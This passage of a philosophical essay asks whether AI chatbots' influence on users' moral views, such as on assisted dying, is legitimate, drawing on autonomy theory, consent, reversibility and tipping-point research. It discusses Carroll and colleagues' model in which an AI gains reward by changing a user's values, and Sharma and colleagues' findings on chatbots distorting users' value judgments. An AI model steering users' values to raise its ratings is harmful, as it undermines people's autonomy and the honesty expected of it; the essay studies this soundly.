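Publishing everything would also be risky, because a detailed account of which phrasings change people's moral views would help anyone trying to change those views. A company could reduce this risk by publishing the direction and size of the effects but showing the methods only to independent auditors.

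No developer appears to publish a report like this. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations comes fairly close in scale, but it did not measure what users believed afterwards.

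## Does later endorsement make a change legitimate?

On the standard of reflective endorsement, a change is legitimate if people approve of their new view after considering it and how they came by it. Suppose the three companies in the imagined country published which way their chatbots lean, and most people who had come to support assisted dying read the report, thought it over and said they were glad to have changed their minds. Many would say this showed the change was legitimate, since nobody seems better placed to judge a change than the people who went through it. But an influence that changes what people value can also change what they approve of.

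### Approving of one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its modern form in 1971, with the example of two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One hates the craving and wishes it did not move him to act, while the other is content with it. Frankfurt thought the craving belongs to the contented addict in a way it does not to the other. In the 1970s Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account of autonomy, in which people govern themselves if they can step back from their desires and approve of the ones that guide them.

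Elsa, who joined the cult that worships jazz, passes the test of later endorsement. She loves the music, and when she reflects on that love, she is delighted by it. But if the cult was thorough, it instilled both the love and the delight. Requiring her to approve of her approval as well would not solve this problem, because the cult could have instilled that too.

Dworkin saw the problem and added that approval counts only if it did not itself come from manipulation, deception or something similar. This is sensible, but applying it requires already knowing which influences are acceptable, so approval can't be used to find that out. Frankfurt instead accepted that it does not matter how a person came by the desires she identifies with, since everyone's character has causes they did not choose.

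Later philosophers mostly followed Dworkin and tried to say which histories are acceptable. In 1991 John Christman proposed judging a desire's history from the person's own point of view. In his account, a desire is her own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, unimpaired and free of self-deception.

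Christman's hypothetical condition is useful for judging chatbots because it covers influences that nobody noticed. The woman whose father is dying may not have noticed that the chatbot put his wishes first, but we can still ask whether she would have minded. The answer may depend on when we ask. Before the conversation, she might have objected to anything that drew her towards a view she rejected, but afterwards she might see the same influence as helpful.

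Alfred Mele's 1995 example of two philosophers is an even stronger argument that history matters. Ann works day and night because she has come to value her work above almost everything. Beth is equally gifted but has other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up, reflects on her new devotion to work and wholeheartedly approves. She and Ann now have the same values and both approve of them, so if only Ann is autonomous, the difference must lie in their pasts. Mele argues that Beth is not autonomous because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her own values, and left her unable to shed the new ones.

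Most people would agree with Mele about Beth. But his verdict depends on what the brainwashers did, not on her approval. Reflective endorsement was attractive because it let the person whose views had changed judge the change, and here an observer judges it for her.

A person's approval of her new view is still some evidence of how she came to hold it, though usually weaker evidence than her disapproval. Suppose 95% of people approve of their new view after an acceptable change and 90% do after a manipulative one, because manipulation tends to produce approval too. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a person's approval would raise the chance that her change was acceptable from 50% to 51%, while her disapproval would raise the chance that it was manipulative from 50% to 67%.

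The experiment with the biased writing assistant shows how hard approval can be to interpret. Participants who kept their new views after learning of the bias may have considered the bias and decided their views were right anyway, or they may have doubted that it had affected them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

People who design AI systems face a practical version of this problem. They usually train a system to maximise a single measure of what a person wants, and if the person's wants will change, they must choose which wants to measure. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out the choice formally. They begin with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI repeatedly chooses an action, the action changes the world, and a reward function scores each step. In their version, the action can also change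 the person whose scores matter. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, including values, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person's state of mind from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step

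A person can therefore score the same action differently at different times. There may be no policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best by all of her scores, and the model doesn't specify which scores to add up.

Their main example is Bob, who starts out with no wish to see conspiracy theories. In each round, an AI either shows him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob gives −100 to a round in which the AI shows him the content and +10 to a round in which it does nothing. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives +100 and −100. Over three rounds, the totals are:

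| Whose judgment counts | AI never shows the content | AI always shows it | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial judgment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's judgment at each moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert him |
| Bob's final judgment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Convert him |

In the middle row, the original Bob rates the first round, but from the second round on he is a conspiracy theorist and enjoys each one. Over two rounds, converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20, but over a hundred rounds, converting him would score 9,800 and leaving him alone 1,000. An AI that plans further ahead therefore has more reason to change him.

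Carroll and colleagues use Bob's case to show how hard it is to compare the scores of two versions of one person. If the original Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, one could argue that his −100 should be much lower when many rounds lie ahead. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own score in reply, and the two could go on adjusting their scores without end.

If Bob's final judgment is the standard, his later endorsement counts no matter how he came to it. An AI that maximised that endorsement would convert him even if there were only one round. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule. People rate an answer after they have read it, so a system can raise its score by winning them over as well as by helping them.

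Using Bob's initial judgment protects him only because he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy content and would draw him back if he lost interest.

A change that many people would welcome can produce the same scores. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule based only on the scores can't distinguish the two cases. The relevant difference might be that conspiracy theories are false, or that Diana can feel for herself what exercise does for her, but the scores only show who approves of what.

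Another limitation is that Bob can score the content but can't separately score the fact that the AI is changing him. Frankfurt and Christman thought this kind of judgment important. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that adding such judgments might help to capture legitimacy and autonomy.

### Rules that allow too much or too little

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and none of the other five solves the problem. An AI could follow the values a person would have had without it. This rule protects Bob but fails Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Without the AI, Derek would keep his ambition, so the AI would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Following his initial judgment leads to the same result.

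An AI that considered only the next step could not plan a long campaign of persuasion, but it would still offer people clickbait, which they enjoy at first and later resent. Designers could instead treat one version of a person's values as the right one, but they would then be deciding what she ought to value.

The two remaining rules are safer and much less useful. One forbids the AI from changing how a person's values would have developed without it, so in most of the examples the AI can only do nothing. The other allows a policy only if every version of the person scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. If several policies pass, the AI must choose one that could not be made better for one version without making it worse for another. Under this rule, the AI leaves Bob alone because the original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, and Diana's trainer never nudges her because she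 objects to nudges when she is tired.

This requirement of unanimity is strict because it covers every version of a person that the AI could bring about. Bob the conspiracy theorist has a veto even if the AI never creates him. A similar rule for moral advice would let a woman's possible future self who thinks assisted dying is murder veto an answer that her present self and most of her other possible selves would welcome.

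Doing nothing is also harder to define for a chatbot than for Bob's AI. When a woman asks whether to support her father's wish to die, any answer has to mention one consideration first. Refusing to discuss the question might suggest that there is something shameful about his wish. Carroll and colleagues admit that a do-nothing option can be hard to specify, and argue that designers should be especially cautious when it is.

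### When a power produces its own approval

The same circularity can arise in a whole society. Suppose that after five years, one of the three companies defends its chatbot's default by citing a poll showing that the public gives patients' wishes about as much weight as the chatbot does. The company says it is only reflecting its users' values, a claim that would have been false five years earlier. If the chatbots changed the public's view, the company is justifying its influence with agreement that its influence produced.

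The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle about governments that would also rule out this kind of defence. He held that a state owes its subjects a justification of its power that they can accept. Under his critical theory principle, their acceptance doesn't count towards justifying the state's coercive power if that power produced the acceptance. *Political Realism as Ideology Critique* (Prinz and Rossi, 2017) explains the test as whether people would keep their beliefs once they realised how they had come to hold them. Christman's condition on a person's history is much the same idea.

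Williams imagined people who believe their social system is just because their instructors told them so, and who trust the instructors because the system gives them authority. These people have no independent way to check either belief. Chatbot users are rarely in that position, since they can also ask a doctor or a priest. Williams was also concerned with claims that people accept only because of somebody's power, but hardly anyone will support assisted dying only because of a chatbot. His principle is therefore little help in judging an influence that slightly affects millions of people who also have other reasons for their views.

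Aytac (2022) objects in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle also discounts acceptance in too many cases. If a ruler discriminates against a minority, the majority may come to feel a bond with the ruler and accept the ruler's authority out of group loyalty. Their acceptance fails Williams's test because the ruler's power produced it. But the ruler used that power against the minority, and may share the majority's bias. Aytac concludes that the majority have a bad reason for their belief but are not dominated, and Williams wanted the principle to detect domination. Aytac would therefore discount people's acceptance only if the ruler whose power produced it also exercised that power over them, directly or indirectly.

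If we extend this revision to chatbots, it has an odd result when users influence other people. A man who has never used a chatbot may come to support assisted dying because his sister, who uses one every day, persuaded him. The companies exercised no power over him, so his approval would count in full even if hers did not. That makes sense if we are asking whether the companies wronged him, but less sense if we are asking how much either sibling's approval is worth, since they may hold the same view for the same reasons.

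Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene argue, against Williams, that people's acceptance of a power carries weight even if the power helped to produce it. This view has some merit, because every lasting government teaches children to respect it. In *Critical Responsiveness*, Rossi (2024) replies with a comparison to peer review. A journal editor would be reckless to rely on a referee's report written by the paper's own author, even though authors can be the best critics of their own work. Similarly, people have reason to distrust a belief that supports a power if that power gave them the belief. The belief may still be true, but they need other grounds for it.

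Rossi wants to make this test empirical. Political scientists already measure how closely governments' decisions match what citizens value. Rossi would add research into where those values and beliefs came from, and discount support that the powerful produced for themselves. Unlike Williams, Rossi applies the test to power that involves no coercion, so Rossi's version fits technology companies better. The test is also a matter of degree, though Rossi does not say how much distortion is too much. People often believe what their society has taught them without any fault in their reasoning, but the more unequal the society, the less they should trust its justifications of that inequality.

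On this account, a company's chatbot is most suspect when it discusses questions that affect the company's own power, such as whether AI needs stricter regulation or whether people should take moral advice from machines. The three companies have no obvious stake in assisted dying, but the poll would still be a weak defence, because it relies on public agreement to justify their influence.

Researchers would have to know how much of the agreement the chatbots produced to discount the right amount, and they can't learn that from existing surveys. Rossi's test is harder to apply to a moral view with many plausible causes than to apartheid South Africa, where historians could show that the official stories about ethnic origins were false.

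### Regret in real conversations

If approval is weak evidence, it is worth looking for regret, as Sharma and colleagues did in their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They also graded each conversation's potential to distort the user's value judgments. To separate distortion from moral learning, they considered whether the user or the chatbot was making the moral judgments. A conversation gets the lowest grade if the chatbot helps a user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives, so a user who changed her mind this way would not normally count as a case of distortion. It gets the highest grade if she systematically hands her moral judgment to the chatbot, for example by telling it that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

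Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since children reasonably defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to defer too. Their grades measure potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows a person's own values.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort value judgments. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer. The chatbot most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner toxic. When the study's measures for beliefs, value judgments and actions are combined, about 5% of conversations about health and about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion. People facing a decision like the one about the dying father may therefore be the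 most likely to hand over a judgment.

The researchers then looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as expressions of regret. They found no cases involving value judgments in the main sample, but about one in 5,600 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretted it. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048%, but most of those users, like Bob after his conversion, kept their beliefs instead of expressing regret.

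The absence of cases involving value judgments is only slightly reassuring, because the study could detect regret only if someone expressed it in the same conversation. A woman who realises a year later that she let a chatbot decide what to think of her father's wish is unlikely to go back and tell it. If the change went deep enough, she will never regret it, and no transcript could reveal the harm.

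In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found some with signs of distorted value judgments. These received a lower share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. That is weak evidence that people notice when a chatbot has distorted their judgment, because the signs often included expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly.

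### A generation that grew up with the new view

Most of these tests require a person who held one view and now holds another. A girl who has asked chatbots moral questions since she was ten may never have had a different view of assisted dying. At 18 she may learn exactly how the chatbots leaned, reflect carefully and sincerely approve of their influence. But she will be judging it by standards she formed partly by talking to them.

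Older people remember when opinion was different, but that does not make the earlier view the right one to judge by, since outside influences shaped their views too. If older generations had always decided which changes were legitimate, Americans who grew up when few people accepted same-sex relationships could have declared the later growth in acceptance illegitimate. Requiring both generations to approve would be like requiring every version of Bob to agree, and almost no change on a question as divisive as assisted dying would pass.

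A majority vote among all living adults would gradually shift the decision to younger people. If adults' ages were spread evenly between 18 and 80, people who had turned 18 since the chatbots arrived would make up about 8% of adults after five years and half after 31.

An ordinary upbringing has the same problem, since children learn both their values and how to assess them from the same parents. Few people conclude that this makes the children's values illegitimate, so a generation's approval can't be worthless merely because its upbringing helped produce it. Children also often reject what their parents taught them, which is some reason to take seriously the approval of those who don't.

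Something similar could be tried with young people who grew up with chatbots. They could learn which side the chatbots had favored on assisted dying and hear the opposing case from people who believe it. If a fair number then changed their minds, the continued approval of the rest would be better evidence that they had judged for themselves. If nobody did, it would be hard to tell whether the case for assisted dying was very strong or the chatbots' influence had been very thorough.

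## Can people consent in advance to having their values changed?

When people approve of a change to their values after it has happened, the change itself may have caused their approval. Consent given beforehand avoids this problem because the person still has her old values when she decides. Patients consent to operations beforehand, but they can usually learn what the surgeon will do and judge it by values that the operation will not change. Someone who agrees to have her values changed may be unable to learn what the change will be, or to judge it by values she will still hold afterward.

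### What a prospective parent cannot know

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, L. A. Paul (2015) argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. On the standard theory of rational choice, a person lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Rough estimates will do, but she needs some idea of how good or bad each outcome would be for her.

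Paul thinks a prospective parent can't know what having a child will be like, and explains why with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room knows every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Beforehand, she couldn't tell whether she would find it joyful or frightening, so she couldn't say what seeing it would be worth to her. According to Paul, a childless person knows as little about what it is like to have a child of her own.

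In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. Tasting durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, for the first time does this, though little depends on the choice to try it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes who someone is, for instance by replacing her core preferences. Having a child is usually transformative in both ways. A prospective parent therefore can't tell how good the outcome will be, and may end up judging it by different values from the ones she has now.

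Paul does not conclude that having children is irrational. Her argument applies only to people who choose by imagining what parenthood would be like, and *Transformative Decisions* (Reuter and Messerli, 2018) found that this was often only a minor factor in people's decisions. The paper gives the example of a woman who gives 40% of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35% to money and 25% to what parenthood would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, and money favours neither option, so its weight is split equally. On these two factors, having a child scores 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575, and staying childless scores 0.175. Even if the unknown factor counted entirely in favour of staying childless, that option would reach only 0.425, so she can rank the two options without knowing what parenthood is like.

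This reply deals with her ignorance but not with the change in her values, since she may weigh money and her partner's wishes quite differently once she is a mother. For moral views, the change in values is the bigger problem. By the present values of someone who opposes assisted dying, coming to support it would be a mistake. Ignorance is a smaller problem for her. She can form a fair idea of what it is like to support assisted dying, because she probably knows people who do, and talking to a chatbot is unlikely to teach her anything as new as seeing the colour red for the first time.

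### Asking people who have already changed

People facing an unfamiliar experience often ask others who have been through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a defence of this practice based on the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside enjoys what they find but can't describe it, yet it seems rational to look.

In a less comforting example, Paul imagines that all your friends and relatives have become vampires who drink only the blood of well-treated farm animals. They tell you that being a vampire is wonderful, and that you can't understand why until you become one. They are sincere, but they are judging by vampires' standards. Similarly, all the evidence might indicate that a happily childless woman would be much happier as a parent. Paul argues that acting on that evidence would require her to give up who she is and become someone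 she does not want to be.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason for doing something. Pettigrew (2023) adapts one of her examples in *Nudging for changing selves*. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and would not exchange them for another. She will then be glad she did not wait, even though she obviously should have.

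Other people's reports may also be a poor guide to one's own case. Sebo and Paul, in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, point out that it is hard to know whose experience is relevant because people vary so much. Testimony about a moral change seems most useful on matters of fact. People who came to support assisted dying while using a chatbot could tell a newcomer how long the change took and whether it caused quarrels at home. They are much less help in judging whether the new view is better, because people who moved the opposite way with another chatbot might recommend their change just as warmly.

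### Giving future selves a say

Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose on behalf of all her selves, past, present and future. Each self values each possible life, and the person choosing now gives each self a weight and adds up the results. With only a present and a future self, the value of a life is:

(present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value)

In one example, someone values staying childless at 12 and adopting a child at 8. If she adopts, she will come to value being a parent at 128. Suppose she gives her present self three times as much weight as her future self. Adopting then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Staying childless scores 12, because her values would not change. On Pettigrew's account, it could be legitimate for a government to nudge her towards adopting, even though she would currently rather not.

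A second example has the opposite result. Someone values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If he becomes a parent, he will value parenthood at only 12 but still prefer it to childlessness, which he will then value at 8. He would approve of the choice both before and after making it. But parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and childlessness scores 120, so nudging him towards parenthood would be wrong. This method improves on just asking people for their approval before and after, because it takes account of how good each life would be as well as which one they prefer.

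The method gives a lot of influence to future selves with strong feelings. In the first example, adopting wins as long as the future self gets more than one-thirtieth of the weight. A future self who had become a zealot could outweigh a moderate present self in the same way. As a safeguard, Pettigrew allows a person to give no weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. But a convinced opponent of assisted dying may find her possible future support for it abhorrent. She could then ignore that self, and the method would give the verdict she started with. The method works better for Pettigrew's examples, which concern what would be good for the person choosing, than for deep moral disagreements.

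Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that there may be no common scale for comparing those selves' values. Carroll and colleagues ran into the second problem in their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Many people have never considered how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge such people only if it has strong evidence that the weights they would choose would favour the nudge. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, much as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He suggests the same objection may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. A chatbot company has much less power than a government over any one user, but may influence far more people than most governments do.

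### Working towards a value one doesn't yet have

Agnes Callard's idea of aspiration fits Daniel's attempt to love jazz. She rejects the assumption that a person must either choose a change by her existing values or have it happen to her. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) compares two changes in her own life. In the first, which she calls self-cultivation, she gave up vegetarianism because refusing her Hungarian relatives' food conflicted with the value she already placed on being a good guest. The second, which was aspiration, began when she started a doctorate in classics with only a vague sense of what was good about the subject. Its value gradually became clear to her as she translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin.

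An aspirant can act rationally because her reasons are provisional. She knows that she grasps the value poorly and is trying to understand it better. Callard thinks many parents approach parenthood this way, with long preparation before and after the decision. If Callard is right, people agree to a change of values through repeated choices more than through a single decision, much as a student keeps choosing to continue a difficult course. The student can't say at the start exactly what she will get from it, but she knows she is trying to change.

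Most chatbot users aren't trying to acquire new values. The woman who asks about her father's treatment, for example, isn't trying to acquire a new view of assisted dying. Her change may be closer to another of Callard's examples, a person who finds that she has lost her accent after years abroad. But the woman may have considered reasons along the way, and Callard counts a change as a person's own work if it responds to what that person takes to be reasons. Callard also assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, and argues elsewhere that her distinction makes sense only for such changes. We therefore can't use her account to judge whether a rise and a fall in support for assisted dying came about equally legitimately unless we first decide which was an improvement.

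### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein 2017) divides the cases into three groups. In the first, people already know what they want, like Luke, who has heart disease and is glad when his doctor's texts remind him to take his pills. In the second, people struggle with self-control, like Ted, who wants to stop smoking and finally quits because of the pictures on the packet. The standard works well for both groups.

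The remaining cases are harder, because people would be content with more than one outcome. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and has no interest in switching. If she had started with an expensive plan that covers more, she would have liked that one just as well. Whichever plan the employer chooses, it can truthfully say that Mary approves. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that the same is true of some transformative experiences. People might be happy whichever way they chose, so the standard gives no unique answer.

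A model's default can have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 people with a dying parent consult a chatbot about assisted dying. 300 firmly support it, 300 firmly oppose it and 400 are undecided. The company is choosing between two defaults, which can influence only the undecided.

| | Default favours patients' wishes | Default favours protecting life |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided people who come to support it | 300 | 100 |
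| Undecided people who come to oppose it | 100 | 300 |
| Total support among the 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Previously undecided people content with their new view | 400 | 400 |

At least 200 people will hold whichever view the default favours, and all of them will be content. The company could choose either default, or switch between them for commercial reasons, and still meet the standard.

One of the two ways Sunstein suggests to choose in such cases is to find out what informed people select when they have to choose actively. The company could show the undecided people both sides at equal length and in random order. If 220 then supported assisted dying and 180 opposed it, the default favouring patients' wishes would be closer to that result. The most popular choice is a reasonable default for a health plan, since anyone who dislikes it can switch. But it would be odd to push the 180 towards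 a moral view because 220 others had reached it. The company would do better to give everyone the balanced version.

The other way is to ask which outcome makes people's lives go better. Paul and Sunstein think this might settle some transformative cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. It is unlikely to settle this one, because people who disagree about assisted dying also disagree about whether an earlier death can be good for someone. A user's own welfare is also the wrong measure when her view affects other people. If she is content with her opinion but her father dies in a way he did not want, her contentment does little to justify the chatbot's influence.

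The standard is still a useful minimum because it can rule out defaults that leave people unhappy with the result, but both defaults here satisfy it.

### Agreeing to a change too gradual to notice

People do not agree to have their values changed just by using a chatbot. Few would read a warning in the terms of service that regular use may affect their moral views, and those who did would not know which views or in what direction. Consent would mean more if the company told users, for example, that its chatbot gave extra weight to patients' wishes, and let them turn this off.

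It is hard to say when a user should decide whether to let a chatbot change her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of falling in love, which can change a person completely although no single coffee or dinner does so. A chatbot's influence could build up in the same way. If each weekly conversation moved a user by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, and every shift lasted, she would have moved 26 points after five years. She might reasonably have agreed to each conversation but refused the total change. Nobody has shown that small shifts add up like this, and eight weeks of quiet persuasion barely moved people in Kalla's experiment.

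The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended small steps as a reasonable way to approach big decisions. A couple can live together before they marry, for example, which makes the change less abrupt and easier to abandon. The couple know what they are trying out, but a chatbot user whose values change in small steps may never realise that there is anything to decide, so the small steps mostly take away her chance to consent.

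A company could ask willing users the same moral questions every year, show them how their answers had changed, and ask whether they wanted to continue. This would help users notice drift they would otherwise miss. But it would also give the company a record of their moral views, and after a few years the users renewing their consent might already have changed a good deal.

Children cannot give this kind of consent. Parents and teachers rightly shape a young child's values without it, but Callard argues that this authority is temporary and that using it becomes disrespectful by the time a student reaches college. Parents might consent to a chatbot on a child's behalf, as they do to medical treatment. But a mother who lets her ten-year-old use one for homework has probably not considered what it will tell him about his grandfather's death. Consent is even harder to settle for a sixteen-year-old,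 who is too old for her parents to decide everything and may be too young to judge what she is agreeing to.

Some people never use a chatbot but change their minds because of people who do. In the earlier example of spillover, non-users accounted for 0.9 points of the 1.3-point rise in national support, so even consent from every user would have covered less than a third of the change. We can't reasonably require everyone's consent, because people influence their friends' moral views all the time without asking. So consent can't be what makes most moral change in a society legitimate, with or without AI.

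### A moral coach for volunteers

Advance consent is most likely to be valid when someone signs up in order to change. Imagine a man who thinks he is too quick to condemn people and pays for three months of AI moral coaching. Before he starts, the company tells him the programme's aims, how it works and how much earlier participants changed. He can stop on any day, and a friend who is not using the programme agrees to tell him if he seems to be changing for the worse.

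If he already values being fair to people, this is self-cultivation, and his consent is about as informed as consent to a fitness programme. If he only suspects that he is missing something, he is more like Callard at the start of her doctorate. Callard thinks aspirants need mentors because they can't manage alone, but must still discover the value for themselves. She remembers a teacher who listened to her answer and replied only, "Another sentence." A coach that worked like this would leave more of the change to him than one that told him what to think.

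Elsa also went to her first meetings freely, so signing up is not enough. The coach would have to leave him able to disagree and quit. A company that charges by the month has a reason to make quitting difficult, whereas Callard's aspirant is trying to stop needing her mentor.

Even a well-run programme would get consent only to the change it described. If the coach also leaned towards one side on assisted dying, the man would not have agreed to that. Such programmes would also reach only volunteers, whereas most people in the imagined country were looking for medical information.

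### Whether a vote could stand in for consent

Many of the people affected can't consent individually, so a country might decide collectively. It could hold a vote on whether chatbots may favor one side on assisted dying, much as countries already decide what schools teach. People who don't use chatbots would have a say, and parents could vote with their children in mind.

A country would face some of the same difficulties as a person. Sebo and Paul argue that groups can also undergo transformative experiences, because a group's decisions can change the values it endorsed in ways its members did not foresee. A company that hires someone or adopts a new policy may end up with different priorities. Similarly, voters who approved a default could not be sure what their country would value twenty years later, and by then the default might have helped shape the electorate that reviewed it.

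A majority cannot consent for anyone else. A nurse who voted against the default because she believes that all killing is wrong has not agreed to let a chatbot change that belief. The vote may give her a reason to accept that the company is allowed to offer such a chatbot, as she accepts other laws she voted against. If using it later changes her view, the vote does not mean she consented to that change.

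## Must a legitimate change be reversible?

Voters who can't foresee where a chatbot's default will lead might still accept the risk if they could change course later. On the reversibility standard, a change in a society's moral views is legitimate only if the society can still undo it. This is less demanding than informed consent, since people don't need to foresee a change they can back out of. But the standard could require any of three things:

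- The old view can return. In the imagined country, support for assisted dying could fall back by 12 points.
- People can still challenge the new view. An opponent of assisted dying can make her case in public and get a hearing, whether or not she convinces anyone.
- People keep the means of revising any view. They have sources other than chatbots, can reason without them, and can change the law by voting.

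A society can have one of these without the others. A country may be very unlikely to return to its old view even though anyone is free to argue for it. Opinion might also swing back and forth because everyone follows a chatbot whose default answer keeps changing. The old view would then return every few years, but people would have lost much of their ability to revise their views for themselves.

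The main argument for requiring reversibility is that any process of moral change may go wrong. John Stuart Mill argued that people have often been mistaken about right and wrong while feeling certain, so a society should protect the freedom to change its mind. Mill was defending free speech, and Ammann extends his argument to changes in values. It applies strongly to model defaults, because an influence that nobody planned or measured is not especially likely to lead to the right view.

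But this argument is about correcting mistakes, so it supports open challenge and the means to revise the new view more directly than it supports an easy return to the old one. If the new view is right, there is nothing to correct, and if it is wrong, the old view may have been wrong too.

### Why a norm can outlast its cause

If the three companies made their chatbots neutral on assisted dying tomorrow, opinion might not return to what it was. Threshold models help explain why, because they assume that a person's willingness to break with a norm depends on how many others have already done so (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*).

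Suppose that people in some country decide whether to accept assisted dying openly as follows:

- 30% accept it whatever others do.
- 20% accept it once more than 40% of people do.
- 25% accept it once half of people do.
- 20% accept it once 60% of people do.
- 5% never accept it.

Let r be the share who accept it now, and F(r) the share whose condition r satisfies. The share who accept it in the next period is then F(r). If r is 30%, that is too few to bring in anyone else, so acceptance stays at 30%. A temporary push to 39% would fade for the same reason. But a push to 45% brings in the people who were waiting for more than 40%, and each group then brings in the next:

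45% → 50% → 75% → 95%

Once acceptance reaches 45%, it will rise to 95% without any further push. To restore the old norm, opponents would then have to bring it down to 40%, a fall of 55 points, although a push of 15 points was enough to start the change. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

Not every society would behave this way. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* finds that a population may have two stable levels of participation or only one, depending on its make-up. If there is only one, a temporary push has no lasting effect.

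Threshold models also fit public behaviour better than private conviction. A nurse who privately opposes assisted dying may keep quiet because her colleagues seem to accept it, and they may be keeping quiet for the same reason. The norm could then survive after most people had stopped believing in it. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), Andreoni and colleagues gradually changed what participants had reason to prefer. In 96% of the experimental societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted.

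A norm can also persist because of how it formed. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports a 30-day experiment in which groups facing a higher risk of collective loss developed stronger norms of cooperation, and those norms held up better when the risk changed.

### Tipping points in experiments

The best-known experiment on tipping points concerned an arbitrary convention. Researchers paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm, then had a minority in each group, who secretly worked for the researchers, push an alternative (Annenberg School for Communication, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*). *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports that these minorities consistently overturned the convention once they reached about 25% of the group.

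AI agents can show similar behaviour. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired copies of a language model at random and rewarded them for choosing the same letter. Populations of 24 soon settled on one letter and kept to it. The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. These agents had to make up from 2% to 67% of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letters. In one case the population abandoned its convention without any such agents.

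*Indirect tipping*, the follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), measured the threshold in both directions. For one pair of conventions, a committed 3% of agents could move a population from the first to the second, but moving it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the population changed by itself in one direction, and no number of committed agents could change it back. A change that starts easily may therefore be hard or impossible to reverse.

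These results are a weak guide to human moral change. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that AI agents still behave inconsistently in social simulations, and Flint Ashery and colleagues do not present their agents as stand-ins for people. An opponent of assisted dying also has reasons that remain when she is outnumbered, whereas no one thinks one letter is morally better than another. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that estimates of the critical minority in real societies range from 0.3% to 40%, so nobody could say whether a 12-point rise would pass a tipping point.

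A norm that is hard to reverse may still not be permanent. *The emergence of consensus* points out that most models treat a consensus as lasting forever once people reach it, while real consensuses are often fragile. Attitudes to unmarried couples living together once seemed settled but changed within decades.

### When models learn from people who learned from models

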